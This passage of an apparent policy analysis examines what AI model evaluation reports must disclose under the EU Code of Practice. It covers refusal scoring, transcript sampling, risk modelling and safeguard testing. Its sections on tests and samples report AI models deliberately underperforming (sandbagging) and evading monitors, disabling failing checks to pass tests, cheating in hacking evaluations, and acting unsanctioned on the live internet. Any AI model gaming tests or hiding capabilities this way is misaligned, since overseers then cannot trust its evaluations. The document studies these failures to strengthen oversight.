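In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' disclosures about elicitation with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each described some of their methods. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Of those five, only xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter.

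The three companies that described their methods left out details. OpenAI wrote that it had used custom training, scaffolding and prompting on GPT-5 where relevant, but did not say in which tests. The companies also allowed very different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reported results within five attempts for some virology tasks, OpenAI allowed 12 in hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. A model that solves a task in 10 percent of independent attempts has a 41 percent chance of solving it within five attempts, 72 percent within 12, and more than 99 percent within 50.

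The institute compared which techniques the companies mentioned, not how well they applied them. Outside testers can also find it hard to check how well a company applied its techniques. When METR assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about how the company had elicited the model's abilities.

### How refusals change a score

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires providers to give their testers enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that might make a model look less capable in tests than it is. It doesn't prescribe a particular fix, and the GPT-6 Astra system card includes three different fixes.

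One way to account for refusals is to count them as successes. OpenAI did this for Astra in four tests of whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work. One test had 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and OpenAI set a warning threshold of 80 percent, based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63.33 percent when refusals counted as failures and 90 percent when they counted as successes. The adjustment raised the number of successes from 38 to 54 by adding 16 questions that the model had refused or not fully answered.

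Another option is to leave refused questions out, as SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test, did in its own tests of Astra. This would leave 44 of OpenAI's 60 questions, of which the model answered 38 correctly, or about 86 percent. This method assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may not be true if those were the hardest or most dangerous. Counting every refusal as a success avoids that assumption but probably overstates the model's ability, and OpenAI describes the result as a conservative upper bound.

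Both methods give scores above the threshold, so the choice between them wouldn't have changed the conclusion, though ignoring the problem would have changed it. In OpenAI's other three tests of laboratory help, the adjustment added between 4 and 15 points but didn't move the model across a threshold.

Counting refusals as successes also distorts comparisons between models, because a reader who sees only the adjusted scores could mistake more frequent refusals for greater ability. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, so its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to safety training, not greater ability.

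OpenAI's third method was to test a helpful-only version of the model for more advanced biological abilities. This gets around most refusals, but the helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, where higher is better. On a test about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. Reporting results for both versions, as OpenAI did here, is safer than assuming that the helpful-only version shows everything the model can do.

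A Model Report would be much easier to interpret if it gave the raw score, the adjusted score, the number of refusals and the method of detecting them. Of these, the Code explicitly requires only the results, which a provider might take to mean the adjusted score.

### Models that recognise a test

None of these adjustments helps if a model holds back without refusing. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could deliberately give wrong answers. In a test of its behaviour, it could act more responsibly than it would with real users, or more recklessly because it believes nothing is at stake.

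Recent models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions and had Astra produce a new final response to each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1 percent at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned.

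OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better behaviour. In the coding tasks, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on awareness that the models put into words.

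However, a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on capability tests and hide it, OpenAI's monitors usually missed it. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Since Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that the model can underperform covertly, but not that it did so in the tests OpenAI used to assess its risks.

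The Code lists a model's ability to tell whether it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, but it doesn't explicitly require providers to report how often a model recognised a test. The best basis for asking for this is again the reference to Appendix 3.2. One of the appendix's aims is to minimise deception during tests, so a description of the elicitation should explain how the provider pursued that aim. A useful description would cover how often the model showed awareness in each test, how the provider looked for it, and whether the results differed when the model showed it. It would also state how much of the model's reasoning the provider could read, because a rate of zero means little if the model can recognise a test without writing that down.

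## What can staff learn from the sample inputs and outputs?

AI Office staff learn about a provider's tests mostly from the provider's own descriptions. The sample inputs and outputs let them see what the model did and judge for themselves whether the score makes sense.

Measure 7.3(1)(f) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. A sample can be a completion, which is a model's reply to a prompt, or the whole trajectory of a longer task. Providers must also include any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a systemic risk. If the AI Office later asks for more, the provider must supply a "sufficiently large number" of random samples from that evaluation.

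The samples' stated purpose is to help with "independent interpretation" of the results and with understanding the risks. In the invented hacking test, five trajectories would show staff what instructions the model received, what the practice servers were like and how the model tried to break in. If the provider had counted a refusal among the five as a failure, staff would have reason to question the 60 percent score, even if the provider's description never mentioned refusals.

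### What five random samples can miss

Whether five samples reveal a fault depends first on how common it is. If a fault, such as a crashing server, affects a share *p* of runs, the probability that *n* random runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that five samples all miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
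| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

With five samples, staff have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault only if it affects about 45 percent of runs or more. Five samples are also too few to estimate how common a fault is. If one of the five is a refusal, the model's true refusal rate is between about 4 and 62 percent by the Wilson method.

These figures assume that readers recognise every fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously assumes that human readers notice 80 percent of faults and AI scanners notice half. By its calculation, ruling out a fault rate of 5 percent or more takes about 75 clean transcripts read by people, or about 120 read by a scanner, instead of 59. Estimating the rate to within about five percentage points takes around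 200 transcripts if the fault is fairly rare.

Staff can learn more from the minimum number of samples by pooling them across evaluations. If a provider runs 12 evaluations with the same scaffold, the Model Report will contain at least 60 samples, which is enough to catch a scaffold fault that affects 5 percent of runs in every evaluation. Pooling doesn't help staff find a fault confined to one evaluation.

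The choice of runs to sample also affects what staff can learn. In the invented test, 8 of the 40 attempts were refusals, so five random samples would include no refusal about a third of the time. Those refusals made up half of the 16 failures, so five random samples from the failures alone would miss them all at most 3 percent of the time.

### Studies in which transcripts changed the conclusion

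Five samples would usually reveal a fault such as frequent refusal. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. About 30 percent of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. The researchers looked into these and found that 95 percent of the model's messages were variants of an apology for not being able to comply. The model had typically entered these apologies through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

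AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. Five random samples would have had an 83 percent chance of including at least one refusal, which any reader would have noticed immediately.

Some common faults are much harder to see. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which a model handles requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then reviewed the transcripts, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the reference answer contradicted the airline policy the model had been told to follow.

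Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The score is the share of tasks a model solves on all five attempts. The models reliably solved about ten tasks in both cases, so the flawed half of the benchmark had added almost nothing but failures.

Five random runs would almost certainly include one of the flawed tasks. But a reader would see only that the model gave a customer a reasonable answer and was marked as failing. They would need the policy, the database and the reference answer to realise that the model might have been right.

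Even researchers who inspect transcripts systematically can miss a large fault. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used an AI tool to search many of the transcripts and found several problems:

- One scaffold for τ-Bench Airline included actual test items among its worked examples, so the researchers discarded its results.
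- In eight cases on a web-browsing benchmark, models found the correct answer online instead of working it out.
- On three benchmarks, models met an obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks.

The search missed a fault in how the leaderboard graded τ-Bench Airline. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grading software ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways. One general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations differently, so only 51 percent of its runs were graded and the rest were recorded as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs, the scaffold's average score rose from 30 to 43 percent, closing a 13-point gap with a scaffold built for the benchmark.

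Much of the increase came from tasks on which the benchmark gives credit as long as the model leaves the database unchanged. But Liu also found 23 runs in which the model had made the required change and still received a zero. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault within five weeks. Nearly half of the scaffold's runs had this fault, so five samples would very probably have included an affected run. But the transcript would have ended with a message to the customer, and only a reader who knew when the grader was supposed to run would have noticed anything wrong.

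Five samples are unlikely to include a rare fault, even one that would be obvious to a reader. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, searched its transcripts for cheating on a benchmark of 498 software repairs. It found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five tasks with code that satisfied the automatic checks without properly fixing the problem. In one case, the model disabled the check that was failing. Five random samples would have had a 95 percent chance of missing all of these runs.

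Five false passes in 498 hardly change a score, so a provider might reasonably ignore them when measuring programming ability. They matter more in an assessment of loss of control, where the question is whether a model ever evades its instructions. Cheating can also be more common. AISI reported in 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating in hacking evaluations had attempted it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent. If that is the share of runs, five random samples would include no cheating 47 percent of the time.

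Staff can use five samples to see what the tasks looked like and to catch frequent refusals or gross scoring errors, if they can see how each sample was scored. Five samples can't establish that a test was free of faults or that a model never behaved dangerously.

### What counts as a random sample

The Code doesn't say what the samples must be random over. Suppose the provider in the invented test runs each of the 40 tasks five times with two versions of the model, or 400 runs in total. It could draw five runs from all 400, or only from the release version. It could even pick one server at random and send all five attempts at it, which would be a poor sample that the provider could still call random.

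Sampling across tasks matters because faults often cluster in a few of them. CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks of a hacking benchmark. In one task, a model was supposed to exploit a specific software flaw to make a server unresponsive. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data instead and got credit. Staff who saw only five attempts at a different task would not learn about this loophole.

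A helpful-only version rarely refuses, so if a provider sends samples from that version alone, staff could miss a refusal problem that lowered the release version's score. The Code doesn't define what counts as a single evaluation, so a provider has to send ten samples if it treats the two versions as separate evaluations, but only five if it treats them as one.

The Code also doesn't guarantee that the samples include failures. If a model solves 90 percent of tasks, five random runs will all be successes 59 percent of the time. That could be a problem in a test of safeguards, where staff may most need to read the few failures.

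Finally, the measure doesn't require the provider to explain how it drew the samples, so staff can't tell whether it left out embarrassing ones. A provider could remove this doubt by sending a numbered list of all runs with their scores and letting the AI Office choose which runs to see in full.

### What each sample should contain

Most of the transcripts in AISI's study of hacking tasks were between 100 and 800 messages long. The Code lists "completions, generations, and/or trajectories" as examples of samples, so a provider could count one completion from the middle of an 800-message run as a sample, though it would be of little use for independent interpretation. Under one of the Code's recitals, its measures should be read in light of their purpose, so staff have a good argument that a sample of a long task should be the whole trajectory.

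The Code is less clear about whether the provider must include the model's reasoning, which companies often hide from users. Measure 7.3(1)(f) mentions only inputs and outputs, whereas Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, explicitly gives outside evaluators access to a model's chains of thought where available. A provider could argue that the drafters would have mentioned reasoning in Measure 7.3 if they had wanted it included. Staff could answer that a trajectory normally includes the reasoning, and that the Glossary lists legible reasoning traces among the ways to show that a result is valid.

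A model's reasoning can change how staff understand a result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Without the reasoning, a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Staff also need to see the model's actions, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chains of thought.

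The measure doesn't explicitly require each sample's score, the reference answer or the grader's explanation. These aren't model inputs or outputs, but staff can't check the scoring without them. When CAISI uses AI models to review transcripts for cheating, it gives them the original score and information about the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Kirgis and colleagues recommend that a log also include the marking criteria and everything the grader saw.

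Staff also need to know which actions in a trajectory the model itself took. Liu found that 68 percent of 2,334 public records from τ-Bench Airline listed actions by the grading software as if the model had taken them. To work out the correct result, the software carried out the reference solution in the same environment, and the system added those steps to the model's record. In 58 records, the model had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. A provider could send such a record in good faith, and it would look to staff as if the model had taken all the correct steps.

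### Trajectories the provider must pick out

Providers must include trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which partly makes up for the small size of the random sample. If a model tried to disable its monitoring in one run out of 1,000, the random sample would almost certainly not contain that run, but the provider would have to include it.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 produced the kind of trajectory that should qualify. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents in a hacking evaluation acting against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Even if each instance came from a different attempt, a random sample of five attempts would have missed all of them about 40 percent of the time.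 AISI's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. The problem would not have been visible from the scores alone.

This duty works only if the provider looks for such runs, but the Code makes inspecting trajectories optional. A provider that never searched its 1,000 runs could truthfully report that it knew of no trajectory worth adding. The provider makes the first judgement about which runs matter, as it does about which results are relevant.

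### How many more samples to request

The Code doesn't define a "sufficiently large" number of further samples, but staff can calculate some starting points. To rule out a fault that occurs in 5 percent of runs, they could ask for 75 transcripts if people will read them. For a fault that occurs in 1 percent of runs, they would need 299 even if they never overlooked anything. When the score is close to the boundary of a risk tier, they could reasonably ask for every run, since a few wrongly graded tasks might change the model's tier.

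Reading that many long transcripts would take people weeks, but AI scanners can do some of the work. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 failed attempts for a single feature, such as a statement that the task was impossible. Scanners vary widely in accuracy, however. One that Mohl and colleagues tested caught 93 percent of the transcripts in which human graders saw that a model could succeed by guessing. Another scanner, which used the same underlying model to look for unclear answer formats, caught only 25 percent. Scanners also raised many false alarms, so staff would still have to read the flagged transcripts.

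The measure sets no deadline for sending further samples and doesn't expressly require providers to keep their transcripts. Measure 10.1 requires a provider to keep its evaluation description for at least ten years after release, but the provider could argue that this doesn't cover the transcripts. If it has deleted them, it can't draw new samples from the original runs, even if the AI Office uses its separate power to request evidence under the AI Act.

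### How to send dangerous content

A random sample from a test of biological or hacking knowledge may contain a correct answer that would help an attacker. The provider can't black out the dangerous parts, because the ban on redactions also covers the samples. A public link would be unsuitable, so a provider that publishes the rest of its report would need to send the samples separately, through the secure channel that Measure 7.7 lets the AI Office specify.

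The Act's general confidentiality rules apply, but the Code has no special rules for handling dangerous samples, such as which staff may open them, where the AI Office should store them or when it should delete them. Private test questions also need protection, even when harmless, because they could leak into training data.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to sensitive transcripts. AI Office staff could similarly read the most dangerous samples on a secure system without receiving copies. Measure 7.7 requires providers to give the Office "access" to the report, which arguably allows this. But staff would need to be able to search the transcripts and run their own scanners on that system, or they would be limited to the few samples they had time to read.

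## What must the report say about what the results mean?

Suppose AI Office staff know exactly how the provider ran the invented hacking test, and they have read enough transcripts to trust the score of 60 percent. They still can't tell how much the model raises the chance that criminals will shut down a hospital's network. The provider has to judge that before release, and the Model Report has to explain the judgement. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* spreads the explanation over several measures:

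| Question | What the Model Report must contain | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How could the harm happen? | Results of the risk modelling | 7.3(1)(c) |
| How will people use the model? | Assumptions and uncertainties about its use and its integration into AI systems | 7.3(1)(b) |
| How likely and how severe is the harm? | The risk estimates | 7.3(1)(d)(i) |
| What reduces the risk? | All safety mitigations, how they meet the Code's requirements, and their limitations | 7.3(2) |
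| Why is the remaining risk acceptable? | A detailed justification, including details of the safety margins | 7.2(1) |
| What would change that conclusion? | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | 7.2(2) |
| How did the provider decide? | A description of the decision, including any outside input | 7.2(3) |

Only the "detailed justification" has to connect these parts, and the Code doesn't define "detailed".

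### Risk scenarios and risk models

The provider decides how many risk scenarios to write and in how much detail, as long as they are "appropriate". The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for modelling how the harm could happen, but Measure 7.3(1)(c) mentions only the results of the modelling, not the method or inputs.

A simple model of the hospital scenario shows why the inputs matter. The criminals have to get into the network, spread through it and then shut it down. If *N* groups try each year, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances of completing each step after the one before, then

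expected shutdowns per year = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Suppose the provider estimates that 20 groups try each year. Without AI, 30 percent of them get in, 20 percent of those spread through the network, and half of those shut it down. That gives 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6 shutdowns a year. Based on the hacking test, the provider assumes that groups with the model get in 60 percent of the time, which doubles the estimate to 1.2.

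The test score helps estimate only *p*₁, not *N*, and only roughly, because nobody was defending the practice servers. If the model let less skilled criminals try, and 60 groups attacked each year instead of 20, the expected number of shutdowns would be 3.6 a year. The Code's definition of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers to entry. But if the report contained only the result, one additional shutdown every 20 months, staff couldn't tell that the provider had assumed no new attackers.

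*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method of this kind by Murray and colleagues. The method breaks a scenario into steps, estimates each step as it would be without AI, and then uses benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate the effect of AI. Researchers have used it to build nine models of cyber risk. But Ziosi and colleagues consider risk modelling for advanced AI to be at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods therefore doesn't yet demand much of providers.

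### Which risks benchmark scores can inform

What a test measures determines whether its score can inform any step of a scenario. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) distinguishes capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, from safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behaviour. A very capable model isn't necessarily very dangerous, and a model with unremarkable general abilities could still help someone carry out an attack. Vanschoren recommends using both kinds of benchmark along with red-teaming, and argues that a simple numerical score can't establish a complete risk profile.

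The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Vanschoren also worked from the third draft of the Code and addressed the different question of which models the Commission should classify as having systemic risk. The study's observations about benchmarks still apply to Model Reports.

Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature, but those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are, in Vanschoren's view, at an early stage. The manipulation examples include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. A high score wouldn't establish that the model could persuade people. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A model might need to handle long tasks to escape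 human control, but the measure doesn't show whether the model would try to escape.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six public benchmarks cover the Code's risks. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. They chose that model by comparing its labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. The Code doesn't state which sources contribute to which of its four specified risks, so the researchers decided this themselves.

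| Specified risk | Share of questions relevant to the risk | Questions on the most closely related ability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

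The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high. Most of it comes from questions about factual errors and social bias. The researchers acknowledge that many of these questions test for false statements only incidentally, because any wrong answer to a factual question counts as one. The 642 questions on manipulation itself make up 0.3 percent of the total.

Prandi and colleagues mostly chose general benchmarks that companies cite in public, and their collection doesn't include specialised tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test or Cybench, so the study doesn't show that providers neglect the other three risks. But a provider that relied on these six benchmarks would have almost no evidence about three of the four specified risks, however many scores it reported. The Code requires providers to report the results relevant to understanding a risk, but doesn't explicitly require them to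 explain which step of a scenario each result informs.

### A trial that is easy to misread

Even a test designed for one of the risks the Code covers can predict harm poorly. A biology benchmark can show that a model gives correct answers about laboratory work, but the risk also depends on whether a person could do that work with the model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught the participants the laboratory techniques.

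The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

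A provider could accurately write that a randomised trial found no significant benefit from AI, even though the interval is also compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by 2.6, from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. Only nine people completed the tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

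Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.
- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- More of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
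- An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with more successes.

AI Office staff couldn't draw a conclusion about a new model from these numbers alone, so a Model Report that cited the trial would also need to describe the models, the participants and the tasks.

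The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 only partway through. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous exchanges), so filtering can't explain the result. But to rely on this trial, a provider releasing a model in late 2026 would have to show that the new model was no more helpful than those older ones, for example by reporting how they all scored on the same tests. If the new model scored much higher, the trial would offer little reassurance.

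The participants were mostly undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They received four hours of training in using AI. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, whereas AISI allowed 50 million for a single attempt at a hacking task. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. But participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result. The provider would have to describe the people in its own scenario and explain whether they would have more skill, more time or better tools than these participants.

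The tasks were easier than a real project in some respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. The conditions were harder in others, because participants had to work alone and only during the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be appropriate for estimating the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

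A provider could also find research that suggests the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer instead of in a laboratory. Access to AI multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. However, novices with and without AI scored about the same on a long-form virology test.

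The results are compatible, because solving a problem on a screen takes different skills from keeping cells alive. But a provider that cited only the laboratory trial would give staff a much more reassuring picture than one that cited only the computer tasks. The Code requires providers to gather such background information, but it doesn't explicitly require them to discuss studies that weaken their case. Providers also measure and present this kind of help in different ways, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* proposes a standard format.

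### Estimates in words or numbers

Under Measure 3.4, the provider can express the probability and severity of a risk as a single rating such as "moderate", as a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or as a percentage range for probability and a range of damage in euros.

There are good reasons to let providers describe risk in words rather than numbers. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the chance that people lose control of an advanced model. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly, and that established risk-management standards accept qualitative measures. Numbers can also create a false sense of precision. If a provider wrote that the annual probability of a catastrophe was 0.3 percent, readers might assume the figure came from data when it was only the average of a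 few employees' guesses. A clear argument about why the model can't complete a step needed to cause the catastrophe might be more useful.

Readers can't easily check or compare likelihoods expressed in words. One provider might use "unlikely" for a 1 percent chance and another for a 20 percent chance. Both would seem right if no disaster occurred within a year, and if one did, both could say that unlikely events sometimes happen.

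The biology trial shows the advantage of writing down numbers even when they are uncertain. When the researchers planned it, they assumed that 18.8 percent of participants without AI would complete the three main tasks, and 40.4 percent of those with it. Subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 percent and 27 percent. The actual rates were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Both sets of predictions were too high and overestimated the effect of AI. If the forecasters had predicted only that AI would be "moderately helpful", it would be much harder to judge how wrong they were.

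The Code gives providers a reason to keep such a record. Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to take into account the limitations of risk assessments, and lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A provider can't calculate how accurate its past estimates were if it expressed them in undefined words.

Risk ratings expressed in words are also hard to combine. The provider must decide whether each individual risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. If a model posed four independent risks, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 8 percent. The provider can't do a similar calculation for four risks it has only called "low".

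A provider could solve much of this problem by defining its terms, for example by stating that "unlikely" means a probability between 1 and 10 percent a year and "high impact" means more than €1 billion in damage. Its estimates would still rely on judgement, but staff could compare them with other providers' estimates and with later events. The Code doesn't require such definitions. Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, finds with colleagues that providers lack specific guidance on presenting estimates that are useful for decisions and still reflect the uncertainty.

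### Risk tiers and safety margins

The risk estimate doesn't necessarily determine whether the provider releases the model. Measure 4.1 lets the provider base its systemic risk tiers on the model's capabilities alone. The provider must consider its estimates when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much weight to give them, so it may base its decision mainly on whether a test score falls below a threshold.

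The provider defines and justifies the tiers in its Safety and Security Framework, the risk-management policy that it sends to the AI Office separately. Staff need both documents to check a decision, because Measure 7.2 doesn't explicitly require the Model Report to repeat the tiers. It does require details of the safety margin. A short explanation of the invented hacking result might read:

> The model scored 60 percent. Our next cyber tier starts at 75 percent, and we apply a safety margin of 10 percentage points. Our safeguards further reduce the risk, which we assess as moderate and acceptable.

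With a 10-point margin, the provider treats 65 percent as the threshold, and the model is still below it. But the provider hasn't explained why 10 points is enough. The model solved 24 of 40 tasks, so the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for its score is about 45 to 74 percent. The upper end is 14 points above the score, so the margin doesn't even cover the uncertainty from using so few tasks.

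The margin also has to allow for much more than sampling error. The Code lists three kinds of uncertainty that it must take into account:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation;
- weaknesses in the safeguards, which people might get around or switch off.

In the invented test, the eight refusals alone could mean that the score understates the model's ability by up to 20 points. A useful explanation would include how much the provider allowed for each kind of uncertainty and why. The Code sets no minimum margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk.

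Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies often fail to include safety margins. They also find that some companies treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop development or withhold the model, while others add specific safeguards and continue. If two providers both report that a model has reached a "high" tier, AI Office staff can't assume that the models are equally dangerous or that the providers will respond in the same way.

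### Assumptions and conditions

A justification is only as good as its assumptions about how people will use the model. For example, a provider might assume that criminals can reach its model only through its own website, where it can detect suspicious activity and close accounts. That assumption would no longer hold if a cloud company began offering the model to its customers without the same monitoring.

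Measure 7.3(1)(b) requires the provider to explain its uncertainties and assumptions like this one. The measure mentions only how people will use the model and build it into AI systems, not uncertainties about test scores or the steps of a risk model. AI Office staff would have to look for those uncertainties in the details of the safety margin or ask for them as information relevant to understanding the results.

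Providers may also overlook some settings in which a model is used. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risk have mostly covered standard external deployment and have less consistently covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes, in which a provider gives selected users special access. If those users get a version with fewer safeguards, an assessment of the ordinary version may not apply to them.

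Under Measure 7.2(2), the provider must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This requirement has practical consequences, because the Code treats the occurrence of a listed condition as an example of a reason to update the Model Report. A provider could write that its justification would fail "if the model's capabilities increased materially", but that would leave it to decide later what counts as material. More useful conditions would be:

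- a new scaffold raises the model's score on the practice servers above 65 percent;
- someone publishes a method of getting around the model's refusals that works in more than 5 percent of attempts;
- another company offers the model without monitoring for misuse.

AI Office staff could watch for the second and third conditions themselves. They could also ask the provider to repeat the hacking test when a better scaffold became available.

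### How strong the safeguards are

The justification for releasing a dangerous model may depend almost entirely on safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who can use it.

Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards more thoroughly the more its decision relies on them. The tests must use state-of-the-art techniques and include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (further training to remove the model's refusals). The provider must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective.

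The reporting requirement is less specific. Measure 7.3(2) requires the provider to describe all the safety mitigations, how they meet the requirements of Measure 5.1, and their limitations. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so the provider must address robustness somehow. But Measure 7.3(2) doesn't mention how many attacks the provider tried, how skilled the attackers were or how often they succeeded.

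AI Office staff have a good argument that they should also receive the results of safeguard tests, because Appendix 3.3 treats these tests as part of the model evaluations and Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires providers to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. A provider could still report that its testers "found no reliable jailbreak" without stating how hard they tried.

With more detail, staff could work out roughly how reassuring such a result is. Suppose testers made 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them failed. The true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a criminal who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Even this may understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures and copy methods that work for others.

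Staff would also need to know whether the provider tested its safeguards together, because separate tests don't show how often they fail on the same request. If the model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and a filter blocks 95 percent, only 0.25 percent get through when the two fail independently, but as many as 5 percent could get through if the same trick defeats both.

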